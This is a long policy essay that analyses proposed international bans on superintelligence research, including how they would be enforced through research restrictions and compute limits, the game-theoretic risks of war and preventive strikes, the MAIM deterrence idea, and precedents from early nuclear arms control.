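Counting chips is not enough, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same hardware. MIRI's draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on training methods that spread the work over many places to escape inspection. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal. Officials would decide which restricted topics researchers could pursue under review and which would be banned. Helping with banned research, including by funding, teaching or publishing it, would also be illegal.

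To enforce these rules, governments would have to track individuals. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top conferences. The main hardware companies employ about a million people, and millions or tens of millions know at least the basics of AI. The drafters think governments could track a significant fraction of the top researchers. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics or were working on related ones, and would monitor their employment. They would also place auditors in high-risk organisations. A researcher's own government could sit in on the interviews to prevent misconduct, but researchers would be watched for what they knew, without being suspected of any offence.

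One precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. It later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the law violates freedom of speech. Other precedents are gentler. In 1975 biologists at the Asilomar conference agreed among themselves not to do certain dangerous experiments with DNA, and from 1994 an international centre gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work.

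But few people ever needed to know how to build a hydrogen bomb, whereas nearly five million have taken a single online course in machine learning. If delay would be dangerous, the head of the Technical Body could also immediately change which topics are forbidden, though the change would need the Executive Council's approval to last beyond 30 days. What a lecturer in Ohio may teach could thus depend on an official whom the American and Chinese governments appoint together. Researchers could ask for a change, but the draft creates no court where they could demand one. Scher and colleagues add that penalties may need to be severe, and suggest that governments might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

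An American court could strike down restrictions on AI research under the First Amendment, but Chinese researchers would have no comparable protection. Restricting research is therefore much closer to authoritarian government than keeping a register of chips is.

### Would daily life change?

According to *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that their measures would hardly affect how most people live or how powerful the state is. The article calls this "astoundingly casual authoritarianism". It argues that a complete ban on research into a general-purpose technology, enforced by militarised international bodies, would put the world on a permanent wartime footing.

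The claim about daily life is plausible, at least for the first few years. Hardly anyone owns eight top-end AI chips, and under MIRI's draft people could keep using today's chatbots. They would miss out on better chatbots and any medicines those might have helped discover, but police would not come to their homes.

The claim about state power is much harder to defend. Governments would gain the power to forbid the main business of some of the world's largest companies, decide where those companies may keep their chips, question scientists about their work and restrict what they publish. Governments already have some of these powers over nuclear technology, but AI is a much larger part of the economy. Scher and colleagues are less casual about this than the book, acknowledging that governments could abuse central control of chips, monitoring of training and tracking of researchers. They propose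 narrow powers and transparency as safeguards. Their draft is narrower than the ban Reason describes, since it allows research on particular applications.

The Internet Governance Project, a group of scholars at the Georgia Institute of Technology, objected on broader grounds in June 2026, after Anthropic said the world should have the option of a pause. The scholars argue that rival states would not open their most advanced systems to one another's inspectors, and that nobody could force a powerful state to comply. They write that a pause that did work would involve "systematic surveillance and control of ICT [information and communications technology] capabilities worldwide".

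This description overstates MIRI's draft, under which ordinary computers and telephone networks in member countries would not be inspected. It is more accurate for countries that refuse to join, because the coalition would have to authorise any sale to them of chips made with 28-nanometre or more advanced processes, including the processors in ordinary laptops and phones.

The same scholars also fear what security agencies do once they see a technology as a weapon. For decades the American government treated strong encryption as a munition and tried to keep it from civilians. Scher and colleagues cite those controls as a precedent for restricting AI research. The Internet Governance Project cites them as a warning, because the government wanted to preserve its own ability to spy on people. The controls can show that a government is able to enforce a restriction, but they also show that officials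 may have their own motives for doing so.

### Why a long halt needs more policing

On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a ban would not have to be "particularly invasive" if humanity stopped AI research now, because a cutting-edge system needs so many specialised chips and so much electricity (*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*). But if progress in chips and algorithms continues, they say, a consumer laptop might be enough for meaningful AI development in ten years.

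In 2023 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, used this possibility to argue against an indefinite pause. He thought there was a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Even a pause meant to be short might last, because nobody can prove that a new system is safe. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a permanent phase-out.

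Barnett argued that AI would become cheaper to build during the pause. The price of computing had halved every two or three years since 1945, and in computer vision, better algorithms had halved the computation needed for a given result about every nine months. Based on estimates of how much computing a human brain does, he thought developers might eventually train a system with human abilities using only about 10²⁴ operations, which is the ceiling in MIRI's draft. Many people could then afford to defy the pause. Governments would have to watch far more people and suppress new algorithms, which small teams often discover and publish freely. Barnett concluded that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. He was unsure of this and did not accuse campaigners of wanting one. He thought a police state would be preferable to an AI catastrophe if one were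 clearly imminent, but he did not think anyone had shown this.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the problem could arise. Suppose somebody owns eight H100s, the most that Yudkowsky and Soares would allow without monitoring. Each chip can perform 990 trillion operations a second, and we can assume that training uses 40 per cent of that capacity. In a year of about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, the eight chips perform:

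8 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 10²³ operations

This calculation assumes that a frontier training run takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly what outsiders have estimated for the largest models of 2025. That is 5,000 times as many as the eight chips perform in a year. If better methods divide the computation needed for the same result by r every year, the eight chips could match that run with a year of computing after ln 5,000 ÷ ln r years. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for MIRI's limit of 16 chips, which would perform 5 × 10²³ operations a year under MIRI's assumptions of lower numerical precision and 50 per cent use.

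| Yearly gain in efficiency (r) | Eight chips at 40% use | Sixteen chips on MIRI's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | About 8 years | About 6 years |
| 6-fold | About 5 years | About 4 years |
| 60-fold | About 2 years | Under 2 years |

The threefold rate is the historical trend that Scher and colleagues take from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others. Ho and others also attribute a 7.2-fold saving to the transformer alone, the design behind almost all current language models. A sixfold rate would require almost one advance of that size every year, and a sixtyfold rate would require slightly more than two. Both faster rates are assumptions, included to show how much the answer depends on r.

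The calculation also assumes that progress is steady and that savings on huge clusters carry over to tiny ones. Eight chips have far less memory than a frontier cluster, so catching up could take longer than the table shows. Even then, the owner would only match the models of 2025, which are not superintelligent. If superintelligence needed a hundred times as much computation as those models, reaching it would take about four more years at the threefold yearly rate.

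The limit on cluster size would have to fall even sooner, because MIRI's draft is meant to keep unmonitored chips well below the frontier. Scher and colleagues calculate that at the threefold rate, the limit would have to shrink by two-thirds each year to provide the same assurance. Starting from 16 chips, it would drop to about five after a year and to less than one after three. According to MIRI, an H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most consumer computers, so the limit would reach ordinary PCs after about four years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

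They propose slowing the progress itself. If companies stopped paying for the research and researchers lost their large clusters, new methods would appear less often. At a yearly gain of only 1.2-fold, the eight chips would take about 47 years to catch up. So a halt could prevent much of the growth in surveillance that Barnett predicts, but it would require policing research and speech from the start.

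The amount of policing needed depends on who makes the discoveries. Scher and colleagues believe a few hundred people may be critical to frontier development, and they quote the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 with the computing budget for a frontier model. If progress depends on these people and their giant clusters, governments could stop most of it by watching a handful of companies. But if Barnett is right about small teams, governments would have to watch tens of thousands of researchers and would still miss some. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with common hardware could work on a different approach to AI without being noticed.

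AI systems can now do some of this research too. In August 2025, the drafters thought that none of the models then available could contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors could largely ignore how people used them. If recursive self-improvement has begun, as Amodei thinks, inspectors can no longer ignore this. A model that can search for better training methods can do so in any data centre where inference is legal. To prevent this, somebody would have to check what users ask the models to do. AI companies already screen requests for attempts to make biological weapons, but a request for help with an algorithm is much harder to tell apart from ordinary programming.

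## Would enforcing a ban on dangerous AI lead to war?

Inspectors and spies may find a forbidden data centre, but they cannot make a government close it. If the government refuses, other states have to either tolerate the data centre or act against it themselves.

In March 2023 TIME magazine published Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a response to the open letter calling for a six-month pause. He wanted governments to shut down every large cluster of AI chips and every large training run, with no exception for militaries. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, he wrote, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs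 less likely.

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that he wanted readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his proposals might cause. He had ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. But he described a conventional strike, not a nuclear one, which the attackers would carry out even at the risk of nuclear retaliation.

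Yudkowsky later told people who accused him of calling for violence that he had called for a law and a treaty. He said that every law ultimately rests on force and that a writer should be honest about that. Some readers still objected. Under a copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one person defended it as a call for treaties "with teeth". Another replied that it went considerably further, because the attacks would also fall on countries that had never signed, and the article's wording supports that reading.

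In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares keep the threat of force and explain how governments should make it. They say the great powers should tell a country that is building a forbidden data centre that they are afraid of the data centre, and invite the country to join the treaty on equal terms. If the country keeps building, the powers should destroy the data centre by cyberattack, sabotage or conventional bombing, even if they face nuclear threats.

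### Who may strike, and on whose word?

The "Protective Actions" article of MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would let any member sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres. The member would need credible evidence that a state or another group, inside or outside the agreement, was working towards superintelligence in breach of the rules or was about to start. It would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". AI develops so quickly that a worried government could describe almost any case as time-sensitive.

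The attacker would have to publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not annex territory or use the strike to overthrow a government. It would not need anyone's permission to strike, but the Executive Council would review the strike afterwards and could call for sanctions if it found the strike unnecessary or disproportionate. If the Council decided such cases by consensus, as it does for challenge inspections, the United States and China could each block a finding against itself.

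The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a sister version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which gives the review to a council of 15 states that decides mostly by majority, a better check on the attacker. However, under the same version, members are to assume that any unauthorised AI development above the treaty's limits aims at superintelligence. A country that trained a model like DeepSeek-V3 would therefore count as pursuing superintelligence, even though the model is far from it. A member would still have to show that bombing was necessary and proportionate, but would not have to show what the country intended.

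Using force against a member that cheats is very different from using it against a state that never joined, because the member has agreed to the rules and promised not to treat a measured strike by another member as aggression. A non-member has made no such promise, and under ordinary treaty law other states cannot sign away its rights. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and the Security Council can authorise force in other cases. Both drafts cite the right of self-defence and say that it may require "pre-emptive actions". But a member could act as soon as the forbidden work was imminent, when an attack by a finished superintelligence might still be years away. That makes the strike preventive, and to the country attacked it would look much like a unilateral attack, except that other states had agreed not to object.

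The drafters hope enforcement would rarely lead to war. In a November 2025 post on states that refuse to join, MIRI proposes to win them over by offering access to the coalition's computers and help with monitoring costs. States that still refused would get no AI chips or chip-making machines, and members would ban imports of their AI services. MIRI admits that a state might still race for superintelligence if it thought it could finish before anyone stopped it. Members that doubted they could stop it might then abandon the agreement and join the race.

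### Why a promise may not prevent a war

War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so some bargain is nearly always better for both than fighting. One reason the political scientist James Fearon gave in 1995 for why states sometimes fight anyway is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot be held to its promise once it grows stronger. Robert Powell showed in 2006 that a large, rapid shift in power can lead to war in this way even if neither side is mistaken about anything.

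Suppose two states, A and B, share something worth 100 a year for two years. If they fight, each loses 10 and the winner takes everything that remains. In the first year A would have an 80 per cent chance of winning. By the second year B will have a powerful AI system, and A's chance will have fallen to 20 per cent.

| | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|
| War in the first year | 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 | 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30 |
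| An 80–20 split in both years | 160 | 40 |
| War in the second year (that year only) | 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 | 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 |

Both states prefer the 80–20 split to war in the first year. But in the second year B could get 70 by fighting, so it will no longer accept 20, and A can get at most 30. Even if B gave A all 100 in the first year, A would get at most 130 in total. A can get 150 by attacking immediately, so it attacks, although both states would have been better off if B could have committed to keeping the 80–20 split.

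Verification can remove A's motive by preventing the shift in power. If inspectors whom A trusts show that B is not building the system, A can expect to be as strong in the second year as in the first, even if it distrusts B's intentions. B could then get only 10 by fighting, so it keeps to the 80–20 split.

The inspections don't have to be perfect. Let q be the probability A assigns to B building the system in secret. If B is building it, A's second-year share falls from 80 to at most 30, so A expects at most 160 − 50q from peace. That drops below 150 when q exceeds 20 per cent. Inspectors therefore preserve the peace in this example if they keep A's suspicion below 20 per cent, but if they find the system, they would give A a reason to attack.

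A promise about how a country would use a powerful AI system is much harder to make believable than a promise not to build one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines whether the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use such a system to threaten their survival. The penalties for breaking that promise might look trivial beside the gains from dominating everyone else. American voters might not punish a president who broke it, and other countries might no longer be able to. A new president could also have different goals. Patell and Guest think restraint becomes more feasible if rivals doubt that AI would bring such dominance, that the United States is about to achieve it, or that the United States would abuse it.

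A state that thinks AI will make its rival overwhelmingly strong has this motive for war, whether or not it believes AI could cause extinction. People who sell AI say it will bring that kind of strength at least as often as people who fear AI do.

### When would a strike seem worth it?

A belief in extinction adds a second motive. Suppose a strike on a data centre carries a 20 per cent chance of starting a war that costs 10 units, while extinction costs 100. The strike's expected cost is 0.2 × 10 = 2. Let p be the chance that the project in the data centre leads to extinction if nobody interferes, and e the chance that the strike prevents this. The strike is worth its cost when

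100 × p × e > 2, or p > 2% ÷ e.

If the strike is certain to prevent extinction, it is worthwhile whenever p is above 2 per cent. If it has only one chance in ten of doing so, p must be above 20 per cent. The last column of the table assumes a war five times as bad.

| Chance that the strike prevents extinction (e) | Risk above which it pays, if war costs 10 | Risk above which it pays, if war costs 50 |
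|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 10% |
| 50% | 4% | 20% |
| 10% | 20% | 100% |

These wars are enormous. If the deaths of all eight billion people alive today count as 100 units of harm, a war that does 10 units of harm kills 800 million, roughly ten times as many as the Second World War. Yet a government that was certain the strike would work would accept such a gamble to remove a 3 per cent risk of extinction. If it also counted future generations, extinction would count as far more than 100 units and the thresholds would be lower still. So critics are right that believing AI could cause extinction can make a terrible war look like the lesser evil.

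A reader of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on the forum LessWrong thought the dispute was "ultimately a question of probabilities". He wrote that nearly everyone would call Yudkowsky's proposals deranged if the risk were 1 per cent, and everyone would support them if it were 50 per cent or more. The table shows that the answer depends just as much on whether bombs would work. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to make governments act. In the middle column, a 10 per cent risk justifies a strike only if the strike has more than a one-in-five chance of preventing extinction. The 10 per cent estimate is also for AI development as a whole, so the risk from any single data centre would be smaller.

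The model leaves out several things, including false intelligence, and most of them make a strike look worse. Suppose there are 1,000 suspicious data centres, of which ten contain forbidden projects. Spies identify nine of the ten but also wrongly flag 5 per cent of the others, or about 50. Only nine of the 59 flagged sites, or 15 per cent, contain forbidden projects. If a government bombed a site on this evidence, the 2 per cent threshold would rise to about 13 per cent, even if bombing always worked. Real spies might do better or worse, but a data centre that trains a forbidden model looks much like one that runs a permitted chatbot.

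The model also includes only one strike, but the owner may rebuild, perhaps underground or across many small sites. A cyberattack had wrecked many of Iran's centrifuges by 2010, yet Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in 2025. If each strike independently had a 20 per cent chance of starting a war, the chance of at least one war would be 67 per cent after five strikes and 89 per cent after ten. A ban meant to last for decades might need that many strikes, although each could also allow more time for diplomacy.

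The chance of war would also depend on which country was attacked, so it would not be 20 per cent everywhere. The two countries most capable of building superintelligence, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Suppose an attack on one of them had a 60 per cent chance of causing a war with a harm of 50, on a scale where extinction is 100. The expected harm would be 30, so a strike that was certain to work would make sense only if the risk of extinction were above 30 per cent. Bombing is therefore easiest to justify against the countries least likely to build superintelligence.

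The calculation includes the harm from strikes but leaves out the benefit of threatening them. Including that benefit would strengthen the advocates' case, because a threat that everybody believes may never have to be carried out.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states will threaten one another's AI projects even without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which an attacker can expect to be destroyed in return.

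Their reasoning starts from a state that makes a bid for dominance through AI. If it loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, its rivals are at its mercy. Either way the rivals cannot afford to wait, and they have a range of ways to interfere:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and learn which parts of the project to target.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil the training, for instance by corrupting data, so that the finished system disappoints.
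3. Hackers openly attack the cooling of a data centre or a nearby power plant.
4. Armed forces destroy data centres or their power supply.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies or hackers might still get in. A state that understands this expects its rivals to cripple any bid for dominance, so it does not make one. Hendrycks and colleagues believe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the AI superpowers. They want the standoff to give states a reason to accept inspections and develop AI more carefully, not to last for decades.

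They reject a voluntary moratorium because armies want the capabilities that would trigger it, and because states will break a treaty that has neither verification nor force behind it. This is a fair objection to a mere promise to stop, but it has little bearing on MIRI's draft, which provides for both verification and force.

Critics doubt that states would know when to act. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also from MIRI, notes that the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. However, they also want companies to protect their models from terrorists, and security good enough for that might keep out some of the spies on whom deterrence depends. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if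 AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

It is also unclear what would provoke an attack, because a bid for superintelligence has no unmistakable moment like a nuclear explosion. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that nobody knows where states draw their red lines on AI, and that a lead of several months might be enough to prompt strikes. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers disagreed about whether red lines for automated AI research would work. One said that the more concrete a line is, the less it corresponds to the danger it is meant to mark. Hendrycks and colleagues regard AI that rapidly improves AI as one of the main routes to both dominance and disaster. Amodei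 wrote in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that AI was already substantially speeding up Anthropic's work on its next generation of systems, yet no government publicly responded with a strike. Rivals may not have considered this a red line, or they may have responded in secret. A deterrent with such unclear red lines is not working as nuclear deterrence is supposed to.

The third worry is escalation. An attack on a power plant can also cut off power to hospitals, and the victim may not see it as limited. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* asks whether AI scientists would become lawful targets if an army relied on their systems. MAIM also lets the most nervous state decide when to attack, because a project is at risk as soon as any one rival finds it intolerable. If each of five rivals had an independent 10 per cent chance of reaching that point in a given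 year, the chance that at least one did would be 41 per cent.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate much of this. They want states to make the steps of escalation common knowledge and to build up their ability to carry out cyberattacks so that they don't need missiles, which they think are probably unnecessary anyway. They also want large data centres to be far from cities, and rivals to demand inspections so that they can tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary chatbot service. AI systems might one day do these inspections and report only whether a site complies. Hendrycks has since argued, with Adam Khoja, that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them". Patell and Guest, who quote this argument, answer that it overlooks the possibility of building trust on purpose. They also note that scholars differ widely on how likely a preventive war over AI is, with Hendrycks and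 colleagues at the high end.

The replies are sensible, but they rely on rivals agreeing on inspections, on what counts as a dangerous project and on how to respond to one. Those agreements would amount to most of a treaty. Without them, states under MAIM would be sabotaging one another based on guesses.

### Would a treaty make war less likely?

Advocates of a ban argue that clear rules are safer than leaving governments to guess. Many arms agreements leave the threat of force implicit. Scher and colleagues put it in writing because they think a government is less likely to start a forbidden project if it knows what will follow, and because written limits make the threat harder to abuse. Their draft also gives suspicious governments an alternative to attacking. A member accused of cheating would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, and inspectors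 could then visit the site. The main benefit, though, would be the halt itself. If neither the United States nor China is building a system that could overpower the other, neither has to attack to stop the other from finishing one.

MIRI is not entirely consistent about how much the threat alone could achieve. Scher and colleagues describe deterrence as "core to the effectiveness of the agreement". But MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that deterrence cannot solve the problem, because some powerful actors are too attracted by the potential gains to be deterred. It compares the agreement to the wartime alliance against Hitler, which aimed to defeat him rather than deter him. If that is right, members should expect to carry out their threats, and the risk of war is higher than the case for clear rules suggests.

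How much a ban would raise the risk of war depends mainly on who stays outside it. If China and the United States both join, the outsiders would have few advanced chips and little chance of making more. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that without global enforcement, a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. The coalition would have that time to try bargaining and sanctions before anyone considered bombing.

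Even a weak outsider could be dangerous. It could not replace its chips as they wore out, so it would know that its chances were shrinking every year. The commitment problem applies here too, because the outsider would have little reason to believe a promise from the coalition not to exploit the outsider's growing weakness. It might therefore make its attempt while it still could. Offering membership on good terms would help, since members could keep their chips under supervision.

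If China or the United States stayed out, the same article would have the opposite effect, because a nuclear power would know that a group of its rivals had agreed in advance to treat its data centres as targets. MIRI does not propose such a coalition and regards both countries as essential. Yudkowsky's TIME piece was less careful, as it did not say which countries had to agree before airstrikes could begin. A ban that included both powers would probably make a major war less likely than an unrestrained race would, but imposing a ban on either of them by force could start such a war.

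One of the two might also join and then leave. Under MIRI's draft, it would have to give a year's notice and give up or disable its large clusters during that year. Afterwards it would still be subject to attack if it worked on superintelligence. But a government that left because it thought its survival was at stake might well refuse to hand over its chips first. The draft also allows chips to remain in use, which shortens the time between a decision to cheat and a finished system. If members destroyed their chips and factories instead, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild. That would leave far more time for measures short of bombing, but everyone would lose the benefits of existing AI.

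Scher and colleagues also mention that American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently disable the chips, or that manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their permission. Either method would let a member enforce the ban without killing anyone. The technology is immature, and each government would have to trust the other not to use the switch during a dispute over Taiwan.

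## What did alarm about nuclear weapons lead to?

Governments faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. From August 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and many people expected the Soviet Union to build them too. Scientists warned that an arms race could destroy civilisation. If alarm about a technology tends to lead to repression, war or government powers that those raising the alarm didn't request, there should be evidence of this from the Cold War.

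Some people feared the bomb in anyone's hands, including their own government's. Others feared the Soviet Union, and thought the bomb was dangerous in Soviet hands but useful in American ones. AI-safety advocates have more in common with people who feared the bomb itself, so the harm officials did out of fear of the Soviet Union is weaker evidence against AI-safety advocacy.

The best historical example of the race claim predates the bomb. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter, which Albert Einstein signed, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The warning helped start American research, although the full effort began only in 1941, after British scientists calculated that a bomb was feasible. The German programme never got far. Szilard feared Hitler more than the technology, but his warning still helped create the weapon he later campaigned against.

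### Russell's ultimatum

The philosopher Bertrand Russell had both fears. He had gone to prison in 1918 for his writing against the First World War, though he never opposed all wars. On 1 September 1945 he wrote in a private letter that only an American war on Russia, followed by a world empire, could save the world, but that he "should not dream of advocating" it. Seven weeks later he published an article that came close to advocating it. He proposed that Western countries form a confederation and invite the Soviet Union to join. If it still refused after time to think, he wrote, war would be justified and a "casus belli would not be difficult to find."

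In December 1947 Bertrand Russell told an audience in London that an alliance should offer the Soviet Union membership and threaten war if it declined. He was inclined to think the Soviets would give way. By March 1948, after a Communist coup in Czechoslovakia, he no longer offered an opinion on whether the threat would work. In May he told a correspondent, Walter Marseille, that he did not think the Russians would yield without war, but he still supported the ultimatum.

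Scholars disagree about whether this amounted to advocating preventive war. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes between wanting to attack at once, threatening an attack while expecting the other side to comply, and threatening one while expecting it to refuse. Perkins finds that Russell publicly threatened war in the expectation of compliance from 1945 to 1947, expected a refusal only in the letter to Marseille, and never called for an immediate attack. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, argues that a threat meant to prevent war should not count as advocating preventive war. Lackey, in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, maintains that Russell did call for preventive war. Lackey had argued earlier that an ultimatum demanding a country's sovereignty hardly differs from a plan to attack it. Perkins answers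 that the Soviet Union would have lost only its freedom to arm and make war, and could have remained socialist.

Perkins is right that Russell's expectation of Soviet compliance matters morally, but it does not make the policy safe. In 1947 Russell called compliance "highly probable". If that meant 80 per cent, he was accepting a one-in-five chance of atomic war. The real chance was probably much higher. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that historians think Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of international control. Russell acknowledged in 1959 that nobody can make a threat without being prepared to have the bluff called.

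Russell's ultimatum is the nearest precedent for the one Yudkowsky and Soares want the great powers to give a country that builds a forbidden data centre. It shows that a humane person who fears for civilisation can end up recommending war. Einstein was just as alarmed and also wanted world government, but he proposed inviting the Soviet Union to join and, if it refused, going ahead without it and letting it join later. Blitz attributes the difference largely to their views of the Soviet Union, which Russell thought had taken on the role of Nazi Germany.

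No government adopted Russell's plan, and many on his own side disliked it. Bone, a Russell scholar, records that in November 1950 the Cambridge University Labour Club, of which Russell was president, voted 28 to 8 to condemn his statements on preventive war. Both superpowers soon had hydrogen bombs, and Russell turned to campaigning for disarmament. History News Network's *Einstein, Russell, and the Bomb* describes the manifesto he and Einstein issued in 1955, which warned that nuclear weapons threatened human survival.

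### Why the United States did not attack

Some generals wanted a preventive war too, including Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay. In 1949 the military writer George Eliot proposed bombing the Soviet Union's atomic plants if it did not accept the American plan for controlling atomic energy. Gentile, who studied American planning for a preventive war, found that the idea was widespread but that leaders often spoke of it cryptically, because Americans believed their country never struck first.

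The historian Marc Trachtenberg named his 1988 article "A 'Wasting Asset'" after the way officials saw the American nuclear lead. The commitment problem gave them a motive to fight before the lead shrank. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The Truman administration disowned the speech. A week later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week.

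In September 1953, a month after a Soviet thermonuclear test, President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state about an endless arms race and wondered whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the most favourable moment. Critics of AI-safety advocacy fear similar reasoning. But Eisenhower did not act on it, and in August 1954 he told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed preventive war. A later National Security Council report called preventive war "not an acceptable course" for the United States or its major allies.

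Zaidi and Dafoe, who draw on a 1990 study by Russell Buhite and Christopher Hamel, give several reasons why the United States held back in the late 1940s:

- It had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and planners did not know where many of the targets were.
- The Red Army could have occupied much of Europe in reply, and millions of people would have died.
- The public was tired of war, and some officials thought an unprovoked attack contrary to American principles.
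- Many officials expected alliances and economic aid to contain the Soviet Union, and thought it would take much longer to build a bomb than it did.

Most of these reasons were practical. A president with more bombs and better maps might have decided differently. But by the time the Americans had hundreds of bombs, the Soviet Union could retaliate with its own. Zaidi and Dafoe think that credible information about Soviet progress could even have triggered a war, so inspectors' reports can provoke an attack as well as prevent one.

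Fear of the bomb mostly made war less attractive. Zaidi and Dafoe note that negotiations over the bomb posed a risk for the American government because they could make the public more aware of its destructiveness and harder to mobilise for military action. Fear of the Soviet Union had the opposite effect. The National Security Council's *NSC-68* (1950), a secret policy paper for President Truman, warned that within four or five years the Soviet Union could deliver a devastating surprise attack. It rejected preventive war in favour of a large military build-up. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"*, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said the aim had been to "bludgeon the mass mind" of government. After the Korean War began, military spending roughly tripled. Acheson used alarm much as the pretext claim predicts, but he used it to get more nuclear weapons, the reverse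 of what the alarmed scientists wanted.

### One world or none

In 1946 a group of scientists published a book, *One World or None*, and a short film with the same title followed. In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2024), Peter Thiel used the film to illustrate his argument that fear could lead people to accept a world state. If he is right, 1946 was a likely time for it, because a terrible war had just ended, the United Nations was new, and the only country with the bomb was offering to give it up.

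American officials proposed much less than a world state. A committee under Acheson, then the deputy to the secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a public administrator, asked a group of experts for a plan. Their leading figure was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb. The experts concluded that inspectors could not catch every cheat as long as countries owned the dangerous plants. They therefore proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations should own the uranium mines and every plant that could help make a bomb, while countries could run safer reactors under licence. The authority would spread its plants around the world so that no country would have a great advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

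President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch made it tougher on violators and friendlier to business. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with his own plan.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, June 1946 | Gromyko, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the industry | An international authority owns mines and dangerous plants | The authority runs dangerous plants, while private firms mine and refine | Each country, with two UN committees overseeing the agreement |
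| When the United States gives up its bombs | At the end of a series of stages | At the end, after a survey of Soviet resources | Within three months |
| What happens to violators | Other countries are warned and have plants of their own | Swift punishment, possibly atomic attack, with no veto | Each country punishes its own citizens, and the Security Council veto remains |

In December 1946 the UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively ended the plan.

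Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several problems could have caused the failure. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium deposits and the state of its research first, while the Americans kept their bombs and could still back out. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that these were the Soviet Union's only two cards and that his government wanted to see both before deciding whether to play. Inspections could not easily have satisfied both sides, because any thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them what to bomb.

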